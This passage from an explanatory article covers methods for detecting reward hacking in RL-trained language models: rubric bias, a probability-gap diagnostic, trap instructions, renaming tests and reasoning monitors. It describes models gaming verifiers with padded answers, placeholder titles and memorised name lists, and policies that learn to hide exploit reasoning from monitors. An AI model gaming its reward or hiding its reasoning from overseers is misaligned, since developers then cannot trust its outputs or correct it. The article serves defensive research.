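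On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. They had become longer and contained more incorrect claims. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and under 9% rewarded verified correctness or avoiding faults. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. The purchasing verifier has the same weakness if it checks for the right order but not for unrequested ones.

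Training with the stronger verifier still roughly halved the decline in overall quality on medical questions. Mahmoud and colleagues did not rebalance the rubrics to test whether the missing penalties caused the remaining decline, and they ran each training configuration with only one random seed.

The comparison also shows that a held-out verifier, even a stricter one, will miss the same failures as the training reward if it omits the same requirements. This model's HealthBench scores had kept rising, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight rewards responses for including particular content. To find missing requirements, the developer needs a judge who assesses the response against the request instead of the list of checks.

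### The policy's own probabilities

The panel requires three expensive models to mark every criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a diagnostic that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the prompt and have the policy write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average of

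log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is usually negative because the rubric makes these answers more likely. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's scores, with coefficients between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that mostly rise together will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of each run, even when the panel's score had already begun to fall. A developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop the runs with the weaker verifier.

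This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof, even though the policy's probabilities are part of the training record, because the diagnostic also uses the text of the rubric. It relies on the assumption that the policy can use the rubric to write better answers, which held in these runs but may not hold for other models. The diagnostic measures only how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

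### Reading rollouts and counting their features

Reading the highest-scoring rollouts is a direct way to find an exploit that nobody anticipated. If 5% of them contain the same exploit, a random sample of 50 will include at least one example 92% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 39%. The top rollout in a group where every outcome check failed is also worth reading, since GRPO may reinforce it too. Because these samples are selected by score, they don't show how common an exploit is overall, which requires a random sample of all rollouts.

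People can also miss wrong work that looks plausible. Flattery, self-praise and needless length are harder to identify as exploits than a broken rule, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says detecting them from raw rollouts is an open challenge. It offers an automated detector and a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in the verifier. Moya and colleagues describe Grift, which groups responses by the updates they would cause, so a person can inspect a few examples from each group.

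Simple counts, such as rollout length, the number of tool calls, and how often the same phrase or tool appears, can show where to start reading. Sudden changes in these counts accompanied several of the failures described earlier, including the answers that shrank to a list of numbers and the shift to a few "safe" tools. But length also changes when a model learns to reason more carefully or to stop repeating itself. Counts can also miss failures. An incorrect order for 4 units has the same length and number of calls as the correct one, so these counts would not reveal the error. A length count can also miss padding, as when the explanations of access decisions cited more irrelevant features but became slightly shorter.

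### Trap instructions

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses trap instructions that encourage a shortcut and make it easy to recognise. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. A model that returns `<<title>>` passes a script that looks for the brackets, but it hasn't written a title. Other traps detect dummy list entries, repeated words or characters that only fill a quota, and section markers copied without content. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions where the response matches at least one of these patterns.

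When scripts alone supplied the reward, the hack rate of a 7-billion-parameter model reached 65.74%. Guo and colleagues then required approval from IntentCheck, a language model judge of whether the response does what the user wanted, and report that this reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. Without IntentCheck, the rate stayed high even with a penalty for drifting from the original model. An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem, since a version without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval.

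A trap for the purchasing agent could be a task in which only an unapproved supplier can deliver by Friday, so any order is a mistake. Traps detect only the shortcuts their designer thought of, so a model with a low hack rate may still have found others.

### Renaming the objects in a task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer still works when the names in the task change. The logic puzzles mentioned earlier each describe several trains and ask what distinguishes the eastbound ones. A proper answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car, while the shortcut lists the eastbound trains by name.

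The researchers rename every train and car, leave the colours and other properties unchanged, and score the model's original answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old train names. The method also exposes disguised lists, which look like general rules but refer to particular cars.

GPT-5 mini took such shortcuts on more than 80 of 1,000 puzzles at high reasoning effort, 32 at medium and none at low. GPT-4o and the other models that Helff and colleagues classed as not trained with verifiable rewards took none. However, the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models known to have been trained with verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts.

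Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence about the cause by training the same 7-billion-parameter model twice. When the reward came from the original puzzles, scores on the original and renamed versions rose together until about step 250, then separated, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

To apply this idea to an agent, a developer would usually have to rename every identifier consistently and run the agent again, because a correct order names particular parts and suppliers. If the agent succeeds with the original names but fails with the new ones, it may have memorised an answer. Renaming cannot reveal a missing quantity check, because an agent that wrongly orders 4 units will do so under either set of names.

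### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can search that text for signs of an exploit. If the model in the digit task wrote that only the last pair mattered, a monitor could flag the rollout even though the verifier had accepted it. Moya and colleagues cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker and colleagues (2025), as an example. They also mention measuring how much reasoning a model needs before its answer passes. Passing a hard task after very little reasoning suggests a shortcut.

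Written reasoning can reveal an exploit only if the policy puts it into words. A policy can pick up a rewarded phrase or a habit of ordering too few units without writing about the verifier. Outside researchers often can't check the reasoning, because developers of closed models may not release all of it. This is one reason Helff and colleagues designed a test that needs only the final answer. Penalizing suspicious reasoning is also risky, as the title of Baker and colleagues' paper suggests, because the policy may learn to leave that reasoning out and keep the exploit.

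### When a detector becomes part of the reward

The same risk applies to any detector. Suppose 40% of a policy's rollouts are exploits and a detector catches 90% of them. If the developer penalises detected exploits, training makes those exploits rarer, but the ones the detector misses still earn full reward and can become more common. The alarm rate falls towards zero whether the policy has started doing the task or has switched to exploits that the detector misses.

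The reward and the detector together form a new verifier, so the argument about two worlds applies again. Guo and colleagues kept their traps out of the reward for this reason. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues likewise warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

Developers still have to repair faulty rewards, and adding IntentCheck or the renamed puzzles to the reward did reduce exploitation. The renamed puzzles test for the property the designer wants, a rule that doesn't depend on names, so a list of trains can't pass, whereas a penalty for a suspicious phrase targets only a symptom. Whatever developers add to the reward, they have to keep some other test out of it. Guo and colleagues could measure IntentCheck's effect only because the policy had never earned or lost reward on the traps.

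After repairing the reward, the developer should usually resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit took over. In the digit task, the model was correct 2.2% of the time after ordinary GRPO. If that rate applied to every prompt, 84% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no correct rollout to reinforce, even with a perfect verifier. At the starting model's rate of 30.5%, only 5% of groups would contain none.
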